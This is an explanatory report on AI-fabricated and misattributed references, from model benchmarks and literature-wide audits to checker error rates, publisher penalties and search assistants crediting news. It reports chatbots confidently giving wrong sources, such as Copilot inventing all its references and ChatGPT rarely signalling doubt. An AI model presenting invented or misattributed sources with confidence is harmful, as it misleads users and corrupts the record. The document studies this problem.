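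Neither rate shows whether Opus 4.8 declined the right requests, because that depends on how it would have answered them. Its refusals prevented many errors if it would have fabricated most of those references, but otherwise they mainly withheld good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, so the choice of denominator hardly affects their rates.

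### How the request changes the rate

Naser tested ten models, mostly small and mid-sized, again without search. They produced 69,557 references on about a hundred topics in four fields. The share Naser classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

When the prompt asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the references failed the check, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work. Rates also varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Both patterns fit the idea that models best recall the most discussed papers.

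The overall rate, about 42%, is lower than the rate for either kind of prompt, probably because the test included a second task in which the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. Copying a reference from a list is much easier than recalling one, so the rates for individual models probably understate how often they fabricate references from memory.

The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that told them not to cite specific papers or authors. Naser concludes from this that requests for citations cause the fabrication. However, the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, not what they would do if a user asked an ordinary question without mentioning references.

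Agreement between models can help users judge whether a paper exists. Of the titles that three or more models named, 95.6% matched a real paper, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model named. Asking the same model three times also helped. Of the titles that came up at least twice, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that came up once. Invented references tend to change from one answer to the next. However, filtering by agreement probably favours famous papers, and agreement on a title is no evidence that the models named the right authors.

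In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista imitated a student's request by asking the free versions of eight chatbots for ten relevant academic references in each of five subjects (*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, 2025). Of the 400 references, 26.5% were entirely correct, 33.8% were real but had errors, and 39.8% were wrong or fabricated.

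The researchers found that 78% of the references to journal articles were wrong or fabricated, compared with 12.9% of those to books. Grok and DeepSeek fabricated nothing, and books made up 80% and 84% of their lists, respectively. The works that several chatbots recommended were nearly all widely cited books, many of them textbooks, so a chatbot could make the task easier by choosing them. When citing books, however, the chatbots often mixed up details from several editions, including the lists of authors, which can change when a textbook is revised.

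Microsoft's Copilot fabricated all 50 of its references. It reused the same ten references in every subject, changing only the titles and journals. It credited "Green, M. L., & Brown, T. J. (2013)" with papers on mechanical design, organic photovoltaics, vascular disease, social movements and eighteenth-century French painting, always in volume 27, issue 4, pages 201–215. Each chatbot answered only one prompt per subject, so the ranking of the eight chatbots is much less certain than the difference between books and articles.

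### What counts as a false reference

Naser's rates also depend heavily on a scoring formula. Each reference received a score out of 100, based on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record:

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

References that scored 80 points or more counted as real. A reference with the exact title and the right year but no correct author scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, so it passes. The 11.4% for GPT-5-mini therefore leaves out many possible wrong-author errors. Topaz and colleagues would count the same reference as an error in the author field if its identifier led to the right paper.

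In other cases, the formula classes references to real papers as hallucinated. Of the references that Naser classed as hallucinated, 58.3% had scores between 65 and 79, often because the title was slightly off. Naser had another model, with web search, look up a sample of 75 references in this range, and it confirmed 71 as real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from about 42% to 17%, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of references whose papers do not exist.

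The threshold also affects how much newer models appear to differ from older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was eight percentage points worse than its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the stricter threshold of 80 points, but less than four percentage points worse at 65. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, the error rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% at the stricter threshold and from 16.7% to 9.3% at the looser one.

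*GhostCite* is broader still, covering 375,440 references generated by 13 models in 40 fields. It found error rates from 14% to 95%, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*.

Other researchers check web addresses instead of bibliographic details. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested systems that search the web, including "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system. This method would miss a wrong author's name next to a working link. It would also count a real page's address as hallucinated if the page disappeared before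 anyone archived it.

### Models that can search

Most people now use chatbots that can search the web. The BibTeX study tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with their developers' own search tools. The researchers chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave each model a paper's title and first author, as in "Attention Is All You Need" by Ashish Vaswani et al., and asked for the full entry in BibTeX, a file format for references that many scientists use.

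The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The most common error was a missing detail, such as a DOI or an issue number. For famous papers, between 60% and 68% of entries were entirely correct, depending on the model. For papers published in 2025 and 2026, the range was 23% to 39%, although the models searched for nearly all of them.

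The researchers suspect that a model often finds the right paper and then writes some of its details from memory. They can't confirm this because the search tools don't show which details came from a web page.

On the BibTeX study's main measure, the author field was correct about 91% of the time, but that measure covered only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already supplied. When the researchers required every author's surname, accuracy fell to 79.6%. Of the 310 entries that failed only the stricter test, a third left out coauthors, 27% differed only in formatting, such as the handling of a multi-part surname, 23% gave largely different names, and 17% added people. The 79.6% is far higher than the 51.7% in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the prompts in the BibTeX study identified the paper and its first author.

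In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July 2026. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 to answer medical questions from 20 recent Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of clinical evidence. All three could search the web. The researchers matched 7,676 citations to real studies and found errors, such as a wrong lead author or year, in 3.0% of them. The rate was 5.9% for Claude, 1.5% for ChatGPT and 0.2% for Gemini. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, matched no real publication.

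Topaz and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, but without a search tool, and it got every field right in only 48.1% of its responses. Search probably explains much of the improvement, but the tasks also differed. Liu and colleagues let the chatbots choose which studies to cite and did not prescribe a reference format, so a trial's name and a link could be enough. This left fewer details to get wrong. Their results are still good evidence that current chatbots with search seldom invent medical studies.

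*MagTrace* (2026) compares models' answers with and without search when they are asked to find papers on the magnetic properties of materials. To count towards the score, a cited paper must exist, be eligible and support the claim. The score was 0.425 from memory, 0.812 with one search, and 0.867 for an agent that could do more. A check that the cited papers exist would have missed those whose abstracts contradicted the claim. Among cited papers whose abstracts the judging model could read, these made up 17% when models answered from memory and 5% with one search.

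For the newest models, such as GPT-6-Astra, the evidence concerns what cited papers contain more than who wrote them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six frontier systems with live search on research questions from newly accepted papers. The systems presented an earlier paper as a near match for the question in 43 cases, and overstated what that paper covered in 34 of them.

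### Giving the model the record

One remedy for errors that a model makes while writing out a reference is to have a database supply the details. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 104 computer science papers, which the model had to identify from descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, 28.2% of the references were perfect. When the model could search DBLP, an index of computer science publications, and wrote the references itself, 47.1% were perfect. When a program copied DBLP's records straight into a file, 82.7% were perfect.

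Nearly all the remaining failures in the last set-up came from vague descriptions that led to the wrong paper. With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, such as changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". It also cut some author lists short. Neither error occurred in the two set-ups with DBLP. Access to a good record therefore accounted for most of the improvement in correct credit. Copying the record directly helped mainly by restoring details that the model had left out, such as DOIs and page numbers.

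The BibTeX study tested a similar tool, clibib, which fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases. In the first setup, the models could call the tool while they searched. GPT-5 got 69.2% of its entries entirely right, up from 46.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70.4%, up from 53.0%, but 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. In the second setup, a program fetched the record after the model had written its entry, and the model then revised the entry without a search tool. Across all three models, the share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct details became wrong.

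The researchers had used the same databases to build their answer key, which could have inflated these gains. When they repeated the analysis for the three fields where they had also consulted an independent index, the improvement was slightly larger.

The comparison favors the second version, in which the program looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the researchers' data. The model in the first version had to find the address or DOI itself, as it would for a user who knows only a title and an author. The first version corrected 49.2% of missing details but only 14.9% of those that belonged to a different work, because looking up the wrong paper returns that paper's record.

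## How false references enter published papers and stay there

### One reference, from draft to correction

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on ways to spot fabricated papers, did not recognise the reference. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

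The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, quote Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, who says the team also used ChatGPT to find possible references and checked them all. Duane calls the false reference "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. Cabanac reported it in January on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published papers. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite Cabanac's preprint.

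This reference was discovered because it named a real researcher, who received an alert from an index and knew what to look for. Nobody receives an alert when the authors named in a reference are invented.

Authors also copy references without reading them. *GhostCite* reports a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in BibTeX entries unchecked, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. A false reference can then pass from one text to the next. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) traced an invented reference in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, to the first version of a 2024 preprint. Ansari infers that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it. However, the preprint and the conference paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an early draft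 of the same work, and the reference may have stayed in the authors' files.

### Counting the excess

Nobody can check the whole literature by hand, so large counts of false references rely on programs that search for each cited title in a database. These searches always miss some real works, so counting every title they don't find as false would greatly overstate the total.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked around this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and humanities) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

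Their program looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the rest were real references that either pointed to non-academic sources or had titles the program had misread. After a language model filtered out the non-academic sources, 2.33% remained unmatched, and a second attempt at reading the titles reduced this to 1.54%. The researchers then looked these up in Google Scholar. A reference passed if it returned a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

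Some real works fail all of these steps, and did so before ChatGPT existed, so Zhao and colleagues do not label any individual reference as false. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat that earlier share as the normal error rate and count only the excess. For example, if 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were false.

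The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Excess share of references | Estimated false references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending these trends to the end of the year gives 146,932 false references in 2025 across the four collections. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The researchers appear to have scaled up the PubMed Central count from their 10% sample, since 0.27% of the sample's references in an average month would be only about 800.

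Zhao and colleagues consider the total conservative. Their program checks only titles, so a reference with a real title passes even if the listed authors are wrong, and the count misses nearly all such errors. The total could also be inflated, because papers written in 2025 cite very recent work that catalogues may not list yet, whereas catalogues have had years to add the work cited in older papers. The Google Scholar step should reduce this bias, and indexing delays would not easily explain why arXiv papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing have more unmatched references.

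The false references are spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few of a model's suggestions without checking them. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share of papers there with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2.0 points.

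Less experienced researchers are more likely to cite works that do not exist. On arXiv, papers with hallucinated references had last authors with 62.1% fewer earlier publications than the last authors on similar papers. On SSRN, the figure was 73.2%. Small teams and people writing alone had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

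### Past the moderators and reviewers

Volunteer moderators, with help from screening software, decide which manuscripts arXiv accepts. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were false, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the non-existent references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

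These two results are compatible because moderators reject relatively few manuscripts. If rejected manuscripts contained just under 6% of all submitted references, and those references were false 4.5 times as often as usual, about 79% of false references would still pass. Moderators mostly stop false references in manuscripts that have other problems too. They do not systematically audit reference lists.

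Journals have more time to check, but they remove few of the false references from papers before publishing them. Researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

This figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it omits any manuscript that an editor rejected because of its references and no other journal took. Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in publications. Publishers may therefore keep out many of the worst manuscripts while doing little to correct the reference lists of those they accept. Editors may not have noticed the problematic citations, though, because journals reject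 weak manuscripts for many reasons.

A journal's standing is a limited guide to whether its references are real. In PubMed Central, the 10% of journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer false references, and the lowest 10% had markedly more. Among the rest, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Who receives the credit

Zhao and colleagues linked the names in arXiv papers' references to researchers' publication profiles to find out whom false references credit. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any profile, so models often invent the people along with the paper. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field.

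Hallucinated references also credited people with male names more often, by 6.4 percentage points (7.6% in relative terms), which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive" in their results, although their abstract states it without that qualification. They use the same word for their finding that the valid references in these papers also favour prominent researchers, but not for the differences in publications and citations.

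The bias towards prominent researchers fits the evidence that models reproduce famous names most easily, but the linking method may exaggerate it. An invented paper by "Y. Zhang" has no true author, so the program can only link it to a Y. Zhang whose work is close to the citing paper's subject. Someone who has published a lot is more likely to fit.

It is also unclear how much these researchers gain. A reference to an invented title adds to a researcher's citation count only if an index links it to them, as Google Scholar did for Cabanac. The bias in valid references could matter more, because those references do count and are far more common. If that bias is real, less prominent researchers lose citations even when every reference is correct.

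Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial, co-written by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references had wrong details or cited articles that do not exist. Some references credited real scholars with articles they did not write, and those scholars may not welcome the credit.

### From the reference list into the index

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, even though it has not found the works themselves. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication but already appear in several papers' reference lists. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* quotes a similar observation from Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*.

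These entries make false references harder to detect, because a reader who searches for the title finds an entry and may conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It accepts a reference if several papers have cited the same title, so it will miss more false references as they spread.

Some indexed papers are real files credited to invented people. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about names that language models repeatedly give fictional experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can upload a document and obtain a real DOI. The records are attributed to journals that do not exist. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index papers under these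 names without verifying them.

A reference to one of these records would be verifiable, since its title and DOI lead to the same document, but checking that the document exists would not reveal that its listed author is made up.

### Why the audits disagree

The *Lancet* audit covered about 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

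The often-quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of false references per 10,000 papers, not the share of papers affected. Tay puts this number at about 4 in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. One in 277 papers is about 36 in 10,000, so each affected paper in early 2026 had about 1.6 false references on average.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were false in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 false references per 10,000 papers. This is about 27 times the *Lancet* figure for the end of that year, although both audits drew on the same archive.

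Much of the gap probably comes from references that the *Lancet* audit left out. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the total as 125.6 million references, of which the audit checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include a reference to one only if the reference carried an identifier that belonged to another paper or led nowhere. Many fabrications may therefore be among the other 28.5 million.

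CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a precision of 91%, meaning about nine in ten of the references the system flagged were fabricated. But as Practical Neurology points out, the researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system found. One in 277 is therefore best read as a minimum.

A hand check supports this reading. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to analyse more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Grounded AI's tool ranked them by risk, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and the reporters could not settle the other 13. Sixty-five out of 4,000 is 1.6%, about seven times the *Lancet* rate for 2025, even though nobody checked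 the publications below the top 100 by hand. The samples differ, however, because *Nature*'s covered all subjects and included books.

At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 would be affected. Zhao and colleagues' similar figure of 146,932 counts references instead of publications and covers only four collections.

Audits of computer science conferences generally report higher rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Nearly 300 papers had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of these were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting. Naddaf and Quill put the number of papers examined at nearly 18,000, and the share with hallucinated references at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

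GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 hallucinated references. It gives the number of papers containing them as 51 in one place and 53 in another. The company says it found hundreds, so the list is incomplete.

For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem ran a program called RefChecker on accepted papers from four conferences. They counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored wrong years and venues. Zhao and colleagues and the *Lancet* audit mostly miss wrong-author errors. About one in 20 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at USENIX Security 2025, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references.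 Some award-winning papers also had them.

| Audit | Papers | What counts as false | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, 2025 | Title matches no publication | 0.22% |
| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, early 2026 | Title matches no publication | 0.36% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Work does not exist, or its details are badly wrong | At least 1.1% |
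| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | Work does not seem to exist | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | Work does not exist | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Work does not exist or its authors are substantially wrong, at least twice in the paper | About 5% |

RefChecker's rate for NeurIPS is more than four times GPTZero's, even though it excludes papers with only one false reference. Part of the difference may be that RefChecker counts "likely" cases, while human reviewers at GPTZero confirmed every false reference on the company's list.

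The estimates by Zhao and colleagues do not belong in this table because they are shares of references, not papers. Even when a small share of references is false, a much larger share of papers can contain at least one. If each of a paper's 50 references had an independent 0.3% chance of being false, 14% of papers would contain a false reference. In practice, false references cluster in certain papers, so the share of papers affected is lower.

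Every audit that compared years found a sharp rise in false references since 2023 or 2024. The audits cannot establish that a language model produced any particular reference, and the *Lancet* letter also mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) and intentional misconduct as possible causes. But neither is new, so they do not easily explain the timing of the rise.

### Does a false reference invalidate a paper?

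Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the NeurIPS board's reply to GPTZero. The board wrote that even if 1.1% of papers have incorrect references because of language models, their content is "not necessarily invalidated". For example, authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it for a formatted reference.

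If this were the usual cause, most of the faulty references would be based on real papers. Some are. One reference on GPTZero's list gives the correct title of WebVoyager, a paper on web agents, but names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". Another credits DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who are known for other work. A reference to MuSR, a test of reasoning, omits two of its authors and adds Kyle Richardson.

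However, Ansari sorted all 100 references and found that only 27 mixed real and invented details in this way, while 66 had nothing in common with any real work. Ansari did the sorting alone, largely from GPTZero's notes, so the boundary between these categories is rough. Still, the board's example probably explains only a minority of the cases.

The board's more general point is correct. Citing an imaginary paper in the introduction does not invalidate a proof or change an experiment's results. Whether a false reference undermines a paper depends on what the reference is for. If a paper takes a competing method's score from a source that does not exist, its claim to have beaten that method has no support. In a review article, the cited studies are the evidence. According to Naddaf and Quill, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that non-existent works should count as fabricated data when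 they directly support the findings of a review or a bibliometric study. CIDRAP reports that review articles had the highest rate of fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit.

A false reference may also be a sign of wider carelessness. When Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the site's penalties, he wrote that if authors did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). The high rate of false references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected gives this view some support. So does the experience of Chris Graf, head of research integrity at Springer Nature. He told Naddaf and Quill that authors can sometimes trace such errors to a cause such as a translation tool and show that the rest of the paper is sound, but that the references more often reflect broader problems.

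One or two bad references are weak evidence that a whole paper is unreliable, and 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers had no more than two, according to Ansari. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the affected papers were probably written by AI or with heavy use of it. But detectors of AI-written text produce false positives, and text written with AI is not necessarily wrong.

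In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis draws a different conclusion from the same defence. He argues that if a paper's conclusions do not depend on a reference, the reference was probably there for show. He proposes that conferences and journals ask for fewer references and require each one to bear on a specific claim. This would leave fewer places for false references, but people could also lose credit for earlier work that influenced a paper without supporting any one claim in it.

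A reasonable way to judge an affected paper is to remove the false reference and see which claims lose their support. If none do, a correction is enough, but it is still needed because the reference to MuSR omits the people who wrote it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most automated checkers split each reference into its parts, look up any identifier, search several databases for the title, and compare the record they find with the reference. Some then search the web for references they could not match. One of RefChecker's scans cost about four cents a paper. The Decoder reports that the tool from *CiteAudit* is free for up to 500 references a day, enough for about ten papers.

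The main difficulty is that false references are rare. Suppose a checker examines 100,000 references, of which 300 (0.3%) are false. It flags 99% of the false references (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the real ones (its specificity).

- It flags 297 of the 300 false references.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,700 real references, which is 997.
- Of its 1,294 flags, 297 are right, or about 23%.

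More than three-quarters of the flags would therefore be false alarms, even though the checker is 99% accurate by either measure. A paper with 40 real references would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

A test with many fabricated references can hide this problem. The *CiteAudit* benchmark has 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated references, according to *MuninAI* (2026). Because nearly a third of the references are false, 98% of the same checker's flags would be correct there. To predict how a tool will perform on real submissions, a buyer therefore needs to know its specificity and the likely rate of false references in those submissions.

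Better specificity helps more than better sensitivity. At 99.9% specificity, about 75% of the flags in the example would be right. Alternatively, a second check of every flag, also 99% sensitive and specific, would raise the figure to about 97%, but only if the two checks made independent mistakes. Often they don't, because some references are hard for both software and people to look up. Many of the publications that *Nature*'s reporters could not settle, for example, cited regional journals in languages other than English. Researchers who cite such journals may face more false accusations.

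*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) shows how an automated audit can overcount false references. It checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI and reported that 17% were untraceable "phantoms". But İlter attributes 78.5% of these to text that the program garbled while extracting it from PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter later retitled the paper "Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?"

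Other checks have also flagged references that were not fabricated. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which marked seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real papers with missing DOIs, altered titles or other faulty details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or valid variants, but manual checks confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

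Spinellis suggests that authors include the official record for every DOI they cite, in a form that a program can compare with the registry, so that checkers have less to guess. The comparison would catch wrong authors as well as invented titles, but references without a DOI would still need another check.

### Screening and penalties

The penalty for a false reference depends on where the authors submit their paper. According to Dietterich's announcement, after a one-year ban, arXiv accepts their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that this condition applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, but for a collaboration of thousands, it would leave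 the main sanction to the collaboration.

In May 2026 arXiv banned a group of authors whose papers had hallucinated references, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which cites *Nature*. Since October 1 it has also limited each author to two submissions a month to protect its nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who handle about 1,000 papers a day. Co-authors could evade the limit by taking turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, compared with about 30,000 a month from March to July.

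arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. It is also testing moderation tools based on language models, but Dietterich says they are far from ready for use. With so many submissions, authors' chances of being caught may be low, and research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that the ban may be impossible to police at scale.

Some conferences now check every paper. During final checks for its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. An automated system flagged possible problems, and senior organisers confirmed that the papers cited references that did not exist. The association treats such references as a violation of its ethics policy whether a person or a model wrote them, so it does not have to prove that anyone used AI.

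ICLR, another AI conference, had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 references in submissions for 2026. The company flagged 9,000 references in about 1,000 manuscripts for manual checks. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many there were. The flags make up 1.3% of the references, the same proportion as in the worked example, which shows why flags need manual checks before any penalty.

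Journals and publishers handle fake references differently. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors are isolated and do not affect the conclusions. Wiley may raise minor issues with the author. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and does not let the authors resubmit them. Johnston uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match those in published papers, then checks them by hand.

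Publishers have retracted some of the works with the most false references. Tay mentions a Springer Nature book on machine learning in which the publisher could not verify 25 of 46 references, and a journal article in which 12 of 14 reportedly did not exist. But most affected papers have only one or two false references, and few of these papers prompt any action. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged in the *Lancet* audit remain uncorrected.

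## How search assistants credit news and web pages

A scholarly reference has a fixed form and often a DOI. A news story usually has no identifier, and the same text may appear on several websites, with or without permission. Readers learn who reported the story from the outlet's name, the byline or a link.

Search assistants, such as Perplexity, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT with its search tool, use web pages to answer questions and put links beside their answers. A link makes an answer easier to check, but it may lead to the wrong page, or to a page that only repeats another newsroom's reporting.

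### From a question to a linked answer

A search assistant relies on an index of web pages, which programs called crawlers collect. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index, selects some pages and passes their text to a language model along with the question. The model writes an answer, and the system attaches links to it. Attribution errors can occur at each of these steps.

A search assistant may find only a copy of a news story. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay off their websites, but their stories often appear on other sites too. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2025) in its lawsuit against Perplexity gives the example of a 2020 story by Jack Nicas about a man with 17,700 bottles of hand sanitiser. Perplexity's search service returned the text under the web address of Gulf News, without Nicas's name anywhere in the result.

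The system may also select a page that repeats someone else's reporting. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked Claude about a cancelled condominium project at a Toronto shopping mall. The facts came from the *Toronto Star*'s reporting, but Claude attributed them to *Toronto Life*. Claude may have correctly named the page it used, but it did not credit the *Star*.

While writing an answer, the model can name the wrong outlet or add a detail from memory that none of the pages contain. If it writes out the web addresses itself, it can invent those too. A program that copies addresses from the search results avoids invented links, but it can still put a real link next to the wrong sentence.

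*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes a case in which Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as a factual source, but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*. The video contained none of the information in the answer.

### Eight assistants and 1,600 excerpts

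In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search assistants could identify a news story from an excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, and they are a useful baseline for later studies.

The researchers chose ten random articles from each of 20 publishers. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to each assistant and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries, 200 per assistant. They checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

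The assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only assistant that declined more often than it answered. The paid assistants, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than the free versions. They also got more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

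DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages, and Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of one of the newspaper's articles. A publisher's work may therefore appear in answers under another site's name even if the publisher blocks the crawler.

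Some of the publishers had deals with AI companies. Such deals often give the companies direct access to articles. *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the assistants identified most accurately. But Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, also has a deal with OpenAI, and ChatGPT identified only one of ten *Chronicle* excerpts and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited copies of three *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites, although the *Tribune* is a Perplexity partner.

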